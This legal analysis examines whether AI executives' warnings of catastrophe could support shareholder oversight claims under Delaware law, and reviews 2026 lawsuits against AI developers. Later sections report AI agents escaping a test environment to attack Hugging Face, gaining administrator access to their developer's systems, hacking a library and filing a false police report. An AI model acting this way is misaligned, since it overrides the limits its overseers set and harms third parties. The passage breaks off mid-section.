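# AI executives' public warnings of catastrophe as evidence in board oversight lawsuits

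## The duty of oversight and what bad faith means

Leaders of several frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly said that their technology could kill very large numbers of people or everyone. Most of these companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly fail to oversee the company. Lawyers call this an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim after the 1996 case that set its terms. It is unsettled whether an executive's public warning could help shareholders win such a claim, and the answer depends largely on what Delaware judges mean by bad faith.

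Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI company tells an interviewer there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The directors read the interview but ask for nothing beyond the short safety briefing they already get once a year. Two years later, an attacker uses the company's model to make a pathogen, and several hundred people die. The company pays fines, settles with the families and loses customers. Shareholders sue the directors and quote the interview on the first page of their complaint. They argue that the board did next to nothing even though the company's own leader had put the risk at 10%. That argument alone would very probably fail.

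### Who can sue, and for what

Directors sit on the board, which has final authority over the company. Officers are the executives who run the company day to day, and a chief executive is usually both. Directors and officers both owe the company a duty of care, which means staying informed and deciding with reasonable attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting honestly in the company's interest. In Delaware, breaching the duty of care takes gross negligence rather than ordinary carelessness, and judges there treat gross negligence as close to recklessness.

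When directors harm the company, the claim against them belongs to the company. Shareholders can bring it only through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, and any recovery goes to the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. The oversight suit that followed ended, as the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In Re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, recounts, with a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing itself and a set of governance reforms. In the pathogen case, too, the families of the dead would need lawsuits of their own. The shareholders sue over the corporate trauma: the fines, the settlements, the lost business. (An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue, so oversight claims can only ever follow smaller disasters.)

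The board normally decides whether a company should sue anyone. Shareholders must therefore ask the board first or show demand futility, meaning that asking would be pointless because the directors could not judge the request impartially. In *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a suit against Facebook's directors, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director is disqualified if he or she got a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability on the claim, or lacks independence from someone who got such a benefit or faces such liability. If at least half the board is disqualified, the shareholders may sue without asking. They must show this at the outset, with specific facts in the complaint.

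The number of directors matters a great deal when the evidence is one executive's interview. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Justice Holland (2006) described an eight-member board with seven outside directors, who had never worked for the company. Shareholders who had damning words from the chief executive would still have needed three of the outside directors to reach half the board.

The company's charter adds another obstacle. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company adopt an exculpation clause, which frees directors and officers from paying damages for certain breaches of duty. Delaware companies routinely have one, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. For directors, the clause covers breaches of the duty of care. It cannot cover disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal profit. It also cannot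 protect officers in a derivative suit, so a chief executive can be liable for damages there even when the clause protects the directors.

So a director whose worst failing was gross negligence pays no damages and therefore does not face a substantial likelihood of liability. This is why lawyers fight over bad faith so early in these cases. Without it, the shareholders usually cannot establish demand futility, and the judge never considers how well the board did its job.

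### Two routes to liability

Delaware law once required very little oversight from boards. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of a company whose employees had broken federal antitrust law. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

The *Caremark* case came before the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, in 1996. It concerned a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal ban on paying for patient referrals. The judge only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, but also read *Graham* narrowly. A board, the judge wrote, must satisfy itself that the company has a way of getting timely and accurate information to the people in charge. But directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic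 failure" of oversight. The judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and reasoned that a demanding test makes capable people more willing to serve on boards, while some threat of liability still keeps them attentive.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter*, and Holland gave it the form that judges still use. Shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which kept them from learning of problems. A red-flag claim is of the second kind. It alleges that directors saw a warning so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. In either case, shareholders must show that the directors knew "that they were not discharging their fiduciary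 obligations".

To meet that last requirement, the directors have to know that they are failing at their own job. Knowing that something might go wrong, or that something already has, is not enough.

Holland also settled that the duty at stake is loyalty. Good faith is part of that duty, so a director with no conflict of interest and nothing to gain can still be disloyal by knowingly neglecting the work. An exculpation clause cannot shield directors from liability for disloyalty, so they can personally owe damages if an oversight claim shows bad faith.

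*Stone* shows how badly a company's compliance can fail without making its directors liable. Employees of AmSouth, an Alabama bank, opened accounts for a Ponzi scheme that had drawn in more than forty clients of an investment adviser. The bank did not file the suspicious-activity reports that federal law requires, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. A federal agency found that the board had overseen the anti-money-laundering program inadequately, but the directors still won the lawsuit. An outside consultant's report described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter and an annual presentation to the full board. The shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and Holland wrote that they were trying to treat a bad outcome as bad faith.

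In the pathogen case, the yearly safety briefing would help the directors in the same way. It is much less thorough than what AmSouth had, but it is far from an utter failure to have any system, and whether a briefing was good enough is a question about the duty of care.

### What *Marchand* added

Shareholders have had more success when the board had no system for overseeing the risk at issue. Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company recalled every product, stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Investigators linked the outbreak to three deaths. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim because managers had given the board reports about the company's operations. The Supreme Court unanimously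 reversed. According to a summary on JD Supra, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for discussing food safety.

Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company had nominally complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's reply that such compliance did not imply any monitoring by the board. A board might leave many other things to managers, but for a company that sells ice cream, food safety was "essential and mission critical", a phrase that Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes.

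Lawyers differ on how much the ruling changed. Jones Day saw no major change. Meson thinks the court sharpened the standard considerably, because it let the claim proceed though nobody had shown that the directors received and ignored a specific warning. Both readings are defensible. The test was still bad faith and the ruling found no one liable, but it made bad faith easier to infer. If the board has no way of hearing about the one risk that could destroy the company, a judge may infer that the directors were not trying to oversee it. Zurn, quoting *Marchand*, writes that directors who try to set up a reasonable board-level system and attend to it have met their baseline duty.

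Without the yearly briefing, the pathogen case looks much more like Blue Bell. The shareholders' best evidence would be the board minutes, which wouldn't mention safety. The interview would be secondary evidence, suggesting that the company's leaders knew which risk was central.

### Disregarding a risk and disregarding a duty

The central distinction here is between recklessness, which is the conscious disregard of a risk, and bad faith, which in an oversight claim is the conscious disregard of a duty.

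Delaware's definition of recklessness comes from its criminal code, which FindLaw's *Definitions relating to state of mind* reproduces. A reckless person is "aware of and consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a given result will follow. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. Corporate judges borrow this definition. In note 149 of the August 2026 Boeing opinion, Zurn quotes the core of it from an earlier case to explain what gross negligence means in corporate law. Zurn says in the same passage that bad faith is different in kind from gross negligence and more culpable. It requires "intentional dereliction of duty" or "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities".

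The 10% risk estimate in the interview does not, on its own, establish even recklessness. It shows that the chief executive was aware of a risk, and few people would deny that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is substantial. But it does not show that the risk was unjustifiable, because the executive may sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh it or that less careful companies would build the same technology anyway. It also does not show disregard, since a company can take a danger seriously and still fail to prevent it.

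Even if the shareholders fill those gaps for the outside directors as well as the chief executive, they have proved only that the board was reckless, which is all the interview seems to prove. Recklessness amounts to gross negligence, which breaches the duty of care, but the exculpation clause removes the damages. The directors therefore face no substantial likelihood of liability, so the board remains fit to decide whether the company should sue, and the judge dismisses the case.

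Two hypothetical boards illustrate the difference. The first discusses the 10% figure for an hour, decides that the existing safety team can cope, and moves on. The decision may be terrible, perhaps reckless, but the directors think they are doing their job. The second board's lawyer tells the directors that they must have some way to learn about safety problems and that the company has none. They decide they would rather not know. These directors have disregarded a duty, and it would make little difference if their chief executive had put the odds of catastrophe at one in a million.

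Holland quotes three examples of bad faith from the Delaware Supreme Court's 2006 *Disney* decision: acting for a purpose other than the company's good, intending to break positive law (binding statutes, regulations and orders), and intentionally failing to act despite a known duty to act. None of them depends on how dangerous the company's product is.

If a danger is great enough, ignoring it can be evidence that directors are also ignoring their duty. If directors believe their company may cause mass death and do nothing about it, it is hard to believe they also think they are doing their job. Judges rarely have direct proof of what directors knew, so they have to infer it from conduct. But this argument depends on the board having done nothing. A board that did a little can argue that it thought this was enough, and Delaware law presumes that directors act in good faith until specific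 facts show otherwise.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* comes close to treating any deliberate failure to monitor as bad faith. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that rewrite the mechanisms by which they improve. Monitoring such systems is expensive, so the essay regards skipping it as a rational economic choice, and therefore as a deliberate failure that could support a finding of bad faith. But a deliberate decision to save money on monitoring is still a decision about risk, and it becomes bad faith only when directors know that they owe more monitoring than they are providing. The essay later accepts that a governance failure alone is not enough. It describes a stronger case in which advisers told the directors that particular design decisions would make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors went ahead without asking for controls.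 Unlike an interview about the odds of catastrophe, such advice concerns the board's own ability to oversee the system.

### Where the companies are incorporated and who owns them

All of this is Delaware law, which governs directors' duties only at companies incorporated in Delaware. These include about two-thirds of the Fortune 500, by Meson's figure, and most frontier AI companies. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, as was Facebook, now Meta, at the time of the *Zuckerberg* case. The exception is SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and xAI began as a Nevada corporation.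 Shareholders suing SpaceX's directors over its AI unit would have to start from Texas law.

Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and generally only one who already held shares when the alleged wrong took place. The plaintiffs in the 2026 Boeing case were a firefighters' pension fund from Oklahoma and two public retirement systems from Ohio. Investors like these can buy Alphabet shares on any trading day, though Alphabet's founders keep a majority of the votes through a special class of stock. OpenAI has far fewer owners. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Large investors with commercial ties to a company have little reason to sue its directors.

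Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which would open its shares to the kind of investor that sues. Those investors would not control the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and stockholders elect only the rest. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

This arrangement is likely to give shareholders more reason to bring oversight claims, because they cannot vote out most of the directors. But it is also likely to make demand futility harder to show, because directors who owe their seats to the trust look more independent of the chief executive than directors whom a founder picked.

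### No Delaware ruling on AI yet

No Delaware court had issued a final decision applying the oversight doctrine to AI governance failures by June 2026, according to lawyers at the firm Akerman in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The Boeing ruling that August, which dismissed an oversight claim over a door plug that blew off in flight, was about aircraft manufacturing. Legal commentary so far deals mostly with companies that use AI rather than build it. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor writing in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI changes only how people prove good faith, not the legal standard, and gives more weight to minutes, reviews and records of who raised which problem. If that is right for companies that use AI, it is hard to see why those that build it would face a different standard.

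It is unclear whether a judge would treat the safety of a frontier model as mission critical, as the court in *Marchand* treated food safety. According to Stanford Law School's essay, this is plausible for companies whose core product depends on self-improving AI, but no court has held it. Blue Bell's ice cream posed an immediate physical danger and was subject to long-standing food regulation, and Delaware judges have not automatically applied the same idea to software. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked updates had let intruders into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The shareholders had not pleaded specific facts that showed bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal.

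## What AI company leaders have said, and the lawsuits that quote them

Plaintiffs filed three lawsuits in 2026 that use AI companies' own warnings against them. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in a single suit on November 12, and California sued OpenAI on November 16. None of these is an oversight claim by shareholders, but they give some idea of how lawyers can use such warnings in court.

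The warnings vary a lot in what they could prove. Only some give odds, some speakers did not yet run an AI company when they spoke, and "things go badly" covers much more than "everyone dies". The table lists the main warnings and each speaker's role at the time.

| Speaker and role | Date | Words | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | About 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Undefined | None given |
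| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction | A decade |
| Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator | February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Human extinction | None given |
| Altman, in the same role | 2015 | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None given |
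| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | October 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Undefined | None given |
| Musk, then starting an AI company | April 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | Collapse of civilization | None given |
| Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with many others | May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Human extinction | None given |
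| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and director of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a research leader there | July 2023 | "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI" | Loss of control | Possibly this decade |
| Google DeepMind researchers | April 2025 | Harms that "permanently destroy humanity" | Human extinction | Human-level AI plausible by 2030 |
| Anthropic, in a share-offering document | November 10, 2026 | "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" | Harm too large to insure | None given |

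### Odds and general warnings

Plaintiffs will probably quote Amodei's 25% more often than any other figure, but it is weaker evidence than they would like. The nonprofits cite it in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a few paragraphs after claiming that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disasters including human extinction. Amodei's figure is the chance that the future goes "really, really badly," which could also mean a dictatorship or an economic collapse. The nonprofits add that the threat he has in mind includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the estimate. The figure also covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how dangerous Amodei thinks Anthropic's own models are.

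Hubinger's estimate is much more precise because it includes an outcome and a deadline. But the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, notes in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) that the estimate was personal and that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic's lawyers would certainly quote the low-risk judgment. Hubinger also leads a research team rather than the company, so his estimate is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's directors believed.

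The general warnings are older and less specific. Altman's two remarks date from 2015, and OpenAI announced its founding only in December of that year. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the February blog post shows Altman recognizing that "his project could lead to an extinction level event", but the post came ten months before OpenAI's announcement.

The "end of the world" remark has a second half, about the great companies that people will build in the meantime. Florida's lawyers and the nonprofits' lawyers give slightly different wordings of it, because each team took it from a different secondary source. Most listeners would hear a joke. Florida insists that it is "no joke" and points out that Altman has stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks. That detail goes back to a 2016 profile by Tad Friend in *The New Yorker*, where Altman was also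 talking about synthetic viruses and nuclear war. (The stockpile included potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radiation and would be of little use against a hostile machine.)

Musk's "summoning the demon" remark has a similar problem. The nonprofits accurately introduce him as the chief executive of SpaceX, but in 2014 SpaceX built rockets and would not take over xAI for another twelve years. The passage they quote from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is even less useful to them. It mentions "many important concerns", including misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence.

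The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is better evidence than any of these. The Center for AI Safety published it, and three people signed it while running frontier AI companies. They ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in writing, which is hard to dismiss as a slip or a joke. But the statement gives no probability and is about what the world should prioritize, so it shows only that the signatories knew of the danger in general, which they would hardly deny.

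### Admissions about control

When a company's leaders admit that they cannot yet control what they are building, the admission is more relevant to a board's job than an estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. Directors can't do much with the estimate, but they can respond to the admission by asking what controls exist and whether the company is paying for better ones.

Sutskever and Leike made the clearest admission in a July 2023 post, *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team that would try to solve the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. The admission is about a future system far smarter than people, so OpenAI could reply that it did not apply to the models on sale. The promise is harder to explain away. The Florida Attorney General, citing reporting in *The New Yorker*, alleges that the team received only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly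 on its oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. If that is right, OpenAI acknowledged a problem and then gave the team working on it a small fraction of the computing power it had promised.

Two less dramatic admissions, neither of which mentions extinction, may be more useful in court. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests with undesirable content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". According to Florida's complaint, the OpenAI team that tests models for catastrophic risks later admitted that its work on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it". Both admissions are about products that OpenAI released to the public, and both describe a particular weakness that somebody could have fixed.

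### Formal documents

A document published by a company is not always better evidence against its board than an interview with its chief executive, even though the company usually takes more care over the document. The nonprofits cite the 145-page Google DeepMind paper of April 2025 through an article in *Fortune*. Researchers wrote the paper to propose ways to prevent the harms it describes. If Alphabet's directors knew of it, they could present it as proof that the company was working on the problem.

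The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote the November 10 amended version of Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company must file with the federal securities regulator to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Federal law requires a majority of the board to sign a registration statement, and investors can sue directors over serious misstatements in it. A director who has signed one can't easily claim to have been unaware of the risks it lists.

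A filing that warns investors of a risk is better proof than any interview that the board knew of it, but it doesn't prove that the board neglected the risk. Companies list every conceivable risk in their filings, largely to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, and directors who warn investors about a danger are not ignoring it.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's essay of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains detailed proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed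 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

A plaintiff can ask why, if the pace is too fast, the company keeps it up. This question is more damaging than an estimate because it concerns something the company is doing now and could in principle stop. The leaders answer that they want rules for everybody, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Directors accused of doing nothing would be glad to have this costly,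 dated precaution in the record.

Both November 30 proposals came too late to be quoted in any of the three original complaints, but Florida's lawyers had already used the September call.

### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, brought ten claims against OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County. Four rest on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is harm to the public that a court can order a defendant to stop. Nine of the ten name Altman personally. Uthmeier alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features to release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

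Most of the complaint is about people who used ChatGPT and people its users harmed. The Florida Attorney General describes a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 after ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun, and a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. Only a handful of the complaint's 309 paragraphs mention extinction.

Uthmeier uses the extinction warnings partly to show that OpenAI and Altman knew their technology was dangerous. He also uses them to support his claim of defective design, under which a product can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. He argues that the defendants released ChatGPT despite knowing its potential for harm, including "according to them—the extinction of humanity". In effect, he is asking the court to take the company's leaders at their word about the size of the risk and weigh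 it against ChatGPT's benefits. This is a stretch, because Altman's 2015 warnings were about superhuman machines and the lawsuit is about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Uthmeier seems aware of the gap, because his next paragraph begins "More immediately" and returns to self-harm and violence.

The evidence for gross negligence, where the defendants' state of mind matters more, is much more specific and doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI catastrophe. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that it did one week of safety evaluation instead of the months required.

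The warnings are also hard to reconcile with the state's claim, reported by the Associated Press in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), that OpenAI concealed serious risks. It is difficult to conceal a danger while telling interviewers about it. Florida can reasonably answer that Altman talked about rogue superintelligence, while parents needed to hear about suicide and dependency. But the state would then be conceding that the famous warnings have little to do with the harms in the complaint.

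OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that the case reached Cannon in July. Florida asked for it to be returned to state court, and by September 10 a federal judge had agreed. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims that merely rely on a breach of federal law.

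That dispute was about which court should hear the case. A private lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting better shows how OpenAI may defend itself on the substance. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. A general prediction that AI may destroy humanity does little to rebut this, because it does not make one student's plans more foreseeable.

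On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. This time the leaders' words were central to the state's case. The state argued that the defendants had publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In a video, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the attorney general's position is that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

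The argument is clever, but an executive who wants limits on every AI company has not agreed to restrictions on their own company alone. The incidents listed in the motion support it better. In one, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The motion is the latest reported step in the case.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

The four nonprofits rely far more on the warnings than Florida does. They sued in San Francisco for an injunction rather than damages, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that they are trying to block further work on the most advanced models.

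Florida accuses OpenAI of lying about safety. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits take nearly the opposite approach and treat the company leaders' warnings as true. After summarizing them, the nonprofits write that the "Defendants are not wrong" and that independent experts agree with them. They want to use the statements to show that the danger is real, and that the companies know about it and know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

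The statements support the first two points reasonably well. For the third, the nonprofits need admissions about control, but the quotations at the front of their complaint are mostly predictions of disaster. A chief executive can believe both that AI might destroy civilization and that his own company's safeguards are the best available. The quotations also come from people at different companies. Altman's fears about AI are not an admission by Google, so a judge will have to consider what each defendant knew and did.

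The nonprofits get more help from recent events. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These incidents were small, but they are evidence of a loss of control that has already happened. They also involve Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

California also requires private plaintiffs bringing this kind of claim to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. That requirement is hard to meet when the main injury is a catastrophe that has not occurred, and the defendants will very likely raise it. California gives defendants thirty days from service to respond, so no formal answer was due before mid-December.

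### California v. OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued under the same law and added a public nuisance claim. Unlike the nonprofits, the state can also collect civil penalties. Bonta did not sue Altman personally. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centers on the Hugging Face breach, which he calls "entirely foreseeable".

Bonta complains that coverage of the breach, along with OpenAI's own account, "evoked science fiction fantasies". The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without proper supervision and with the usual safeguards deliberately left out. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the breach that its agents had already escaped.

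Bonta points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it hard for the company to call one unforeseeable. OpenAI also repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, assurances that Bonta alleges were misleading. The warnings and assurances are much more useful together than separately because they show that OpenAI knew of the danger and claimed to have dealt with it. The warnings also concern the same kind of harm that followed. An extinction estimate does not, and it isn't paired with a claim that the company had dealt with the danger.

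To show urgency, California Attorney General Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The most striking admission in the complaint is OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If reports of those incidents reached the board, shareholders could ask what the directors did about them. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited documents, so the full record may take a while to emerge. As in the nonprofits' case, OpenAI's formal response was not yet due in early December.

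### How these claims differ from an oversight claim

All three suits concern companies' treatment of outsiders, whereas an oversight claim, like the one in the derivative suit against Alphabet's board, concerns directors' failure to fulfill their duties to the company. Oversight claims also require a very different state of mind.

Several of Florida's claims don't require proof of a guilty state of mind. A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and negligence requires only carelessness. Under the state's consumer law, a violation is willful, and can bring a penalty of up to $10,000, if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Proving only that a defendant should have known would not be enough to show bad faith.

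The gross negligence claim sounds closest to Delaware's test, but it concerns disregard of a risk to the public. The Florida Attorney General alleges a "conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of people in Florida, and a court could accept that allegation in full without finding that any director had disregarded a duty to the company. Fraud has a higher bar because it ordinarily requires a speaker to know that a statement is false, but that knowledge is about the product. Somebody at OpenAI might know that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers while its directors sincerely believe they are supervising the company well.

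California's Unfair Competition Law generally doesn't require intent, but a public nuisance claim can require proof that the company knew of a danger. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court asked whether the manufacturers had promoted the paint for use in homes while actually knowing of the hazard. This may be one reason Bonta stresses how long OpenAI has been warning about cyberattacks. In a nuisance case, what a company's engineers and managers knew can count as the company's knowledge, while shareholders suing over board oversight need to show what at least half the directors knew.

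These suits could still help shareholders indirectly. If either state wins, the penalties would be a corporate trauma that shareholders could sue over, and the judgment might establish that the company broke the law. The complaints also point to documents that shareholders would want to see.

Florida's complaint contains some evidence about OpenAI's board, most of it from *The New Yorker* and from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Uthmeier alleges that in December 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4. The directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. Sutskever later sent the board memos accusing Altman of deceiving directors and executives about safety procedures. Leike emailed the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting products and revenue ahead of safety.

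Those messages went to directors, described particular failures and called for a response. They would be far better evidence for shareholders than the warnings in the table, if shareholders could use them. But in November 2023 the board fired Altman for not being candid with it, so it would be hard to argue that the directors ignored the messages. Altman returned within days and a new board took over. The old board also governed a nonprofit, which had no shareholders to bring a derivative suit. A shareholder of today's OpenAI would need similar messages sent to the current directors, and evidence that those directors read them and did nothing.

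## When a warning counts as a red flag

In August 2026, Zurn dismissed the second oversight suit against Boeing's board, finding that the directors had read about safety problems at every meeting for years without seeing a red flag in the legal sense. The ruling describes in detail what a warning needs before a judge will infer bad faith from how directors treated it. Most of what AI executives have said in public falls well short of that standard.

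### The door plug and the 95 pages

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that seals an unused exit, blew off at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had taken them out to repair defective rivets and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without a quality inspection and left no record of removing anything.

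The injuries were slight, but regulators grounded 171 planes, capped production of the 737 MAX and listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance by Boeing. The Justice Department concluded that the company had broken the agreement that let it avoid prosecution after the two earlier crashes.

Boeing's board had rebuilt its safety oversight after those crashes, partly under its earlier settlement with shareholders. A committee of independent directors with relevant expertise met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 to review aircraft safety. The full board discussed safety at every meeting, and the audit committee received a yearly report on the company's main compliance risks.

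The shareholders obtained these papers before suing and filled 95 pages of their complaint with them. Those pages covered problems such as inexperienced workers, faulty parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft, poor control of tools and bad recordkeeping, and the shareholders treated nearly every update as a red flag. Zurn repeated a line from the defendants' brief, "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and objected that the shareholders' approach would turn thorough reporting, which the oversight duty exists to encourage, into evidence of disloyalty.

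The opinion applies four requirements from earlier cases. The warning must have reached the directors. It must have indicated that the company was breaking the law or heading for a corporate trauma. The need to act must have been so plain that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty. The warning must also have resembled the harm that followed. Everything in the 95 pages failed at least one of these requirements.

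### The breach of Hugging Face

An AI company's directors might hear their chief executive estimate the odds of human extinction, read a company paper warning that AI will make cyberattacks easier, or receive an internal report that the company's own agents have escaped from a test. These warnings lead to very different results under the *Boeing* tests, and OpenAI's troubles in 2026 show why.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

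OpenAI and outside parties have since identified similar attacks. According to the complaint, the targets included databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Experimental agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

OpenAI officials allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That number is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how many were serious, and California complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". Even if valid, that objection has no bearing on what the directors knew.

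Shareholders could sue over the breach itself, in which case only warnings from before July 2026 would count. Or, if a worse accident happens later, they could argue that the breach was the red flag.

### Reaching the directors

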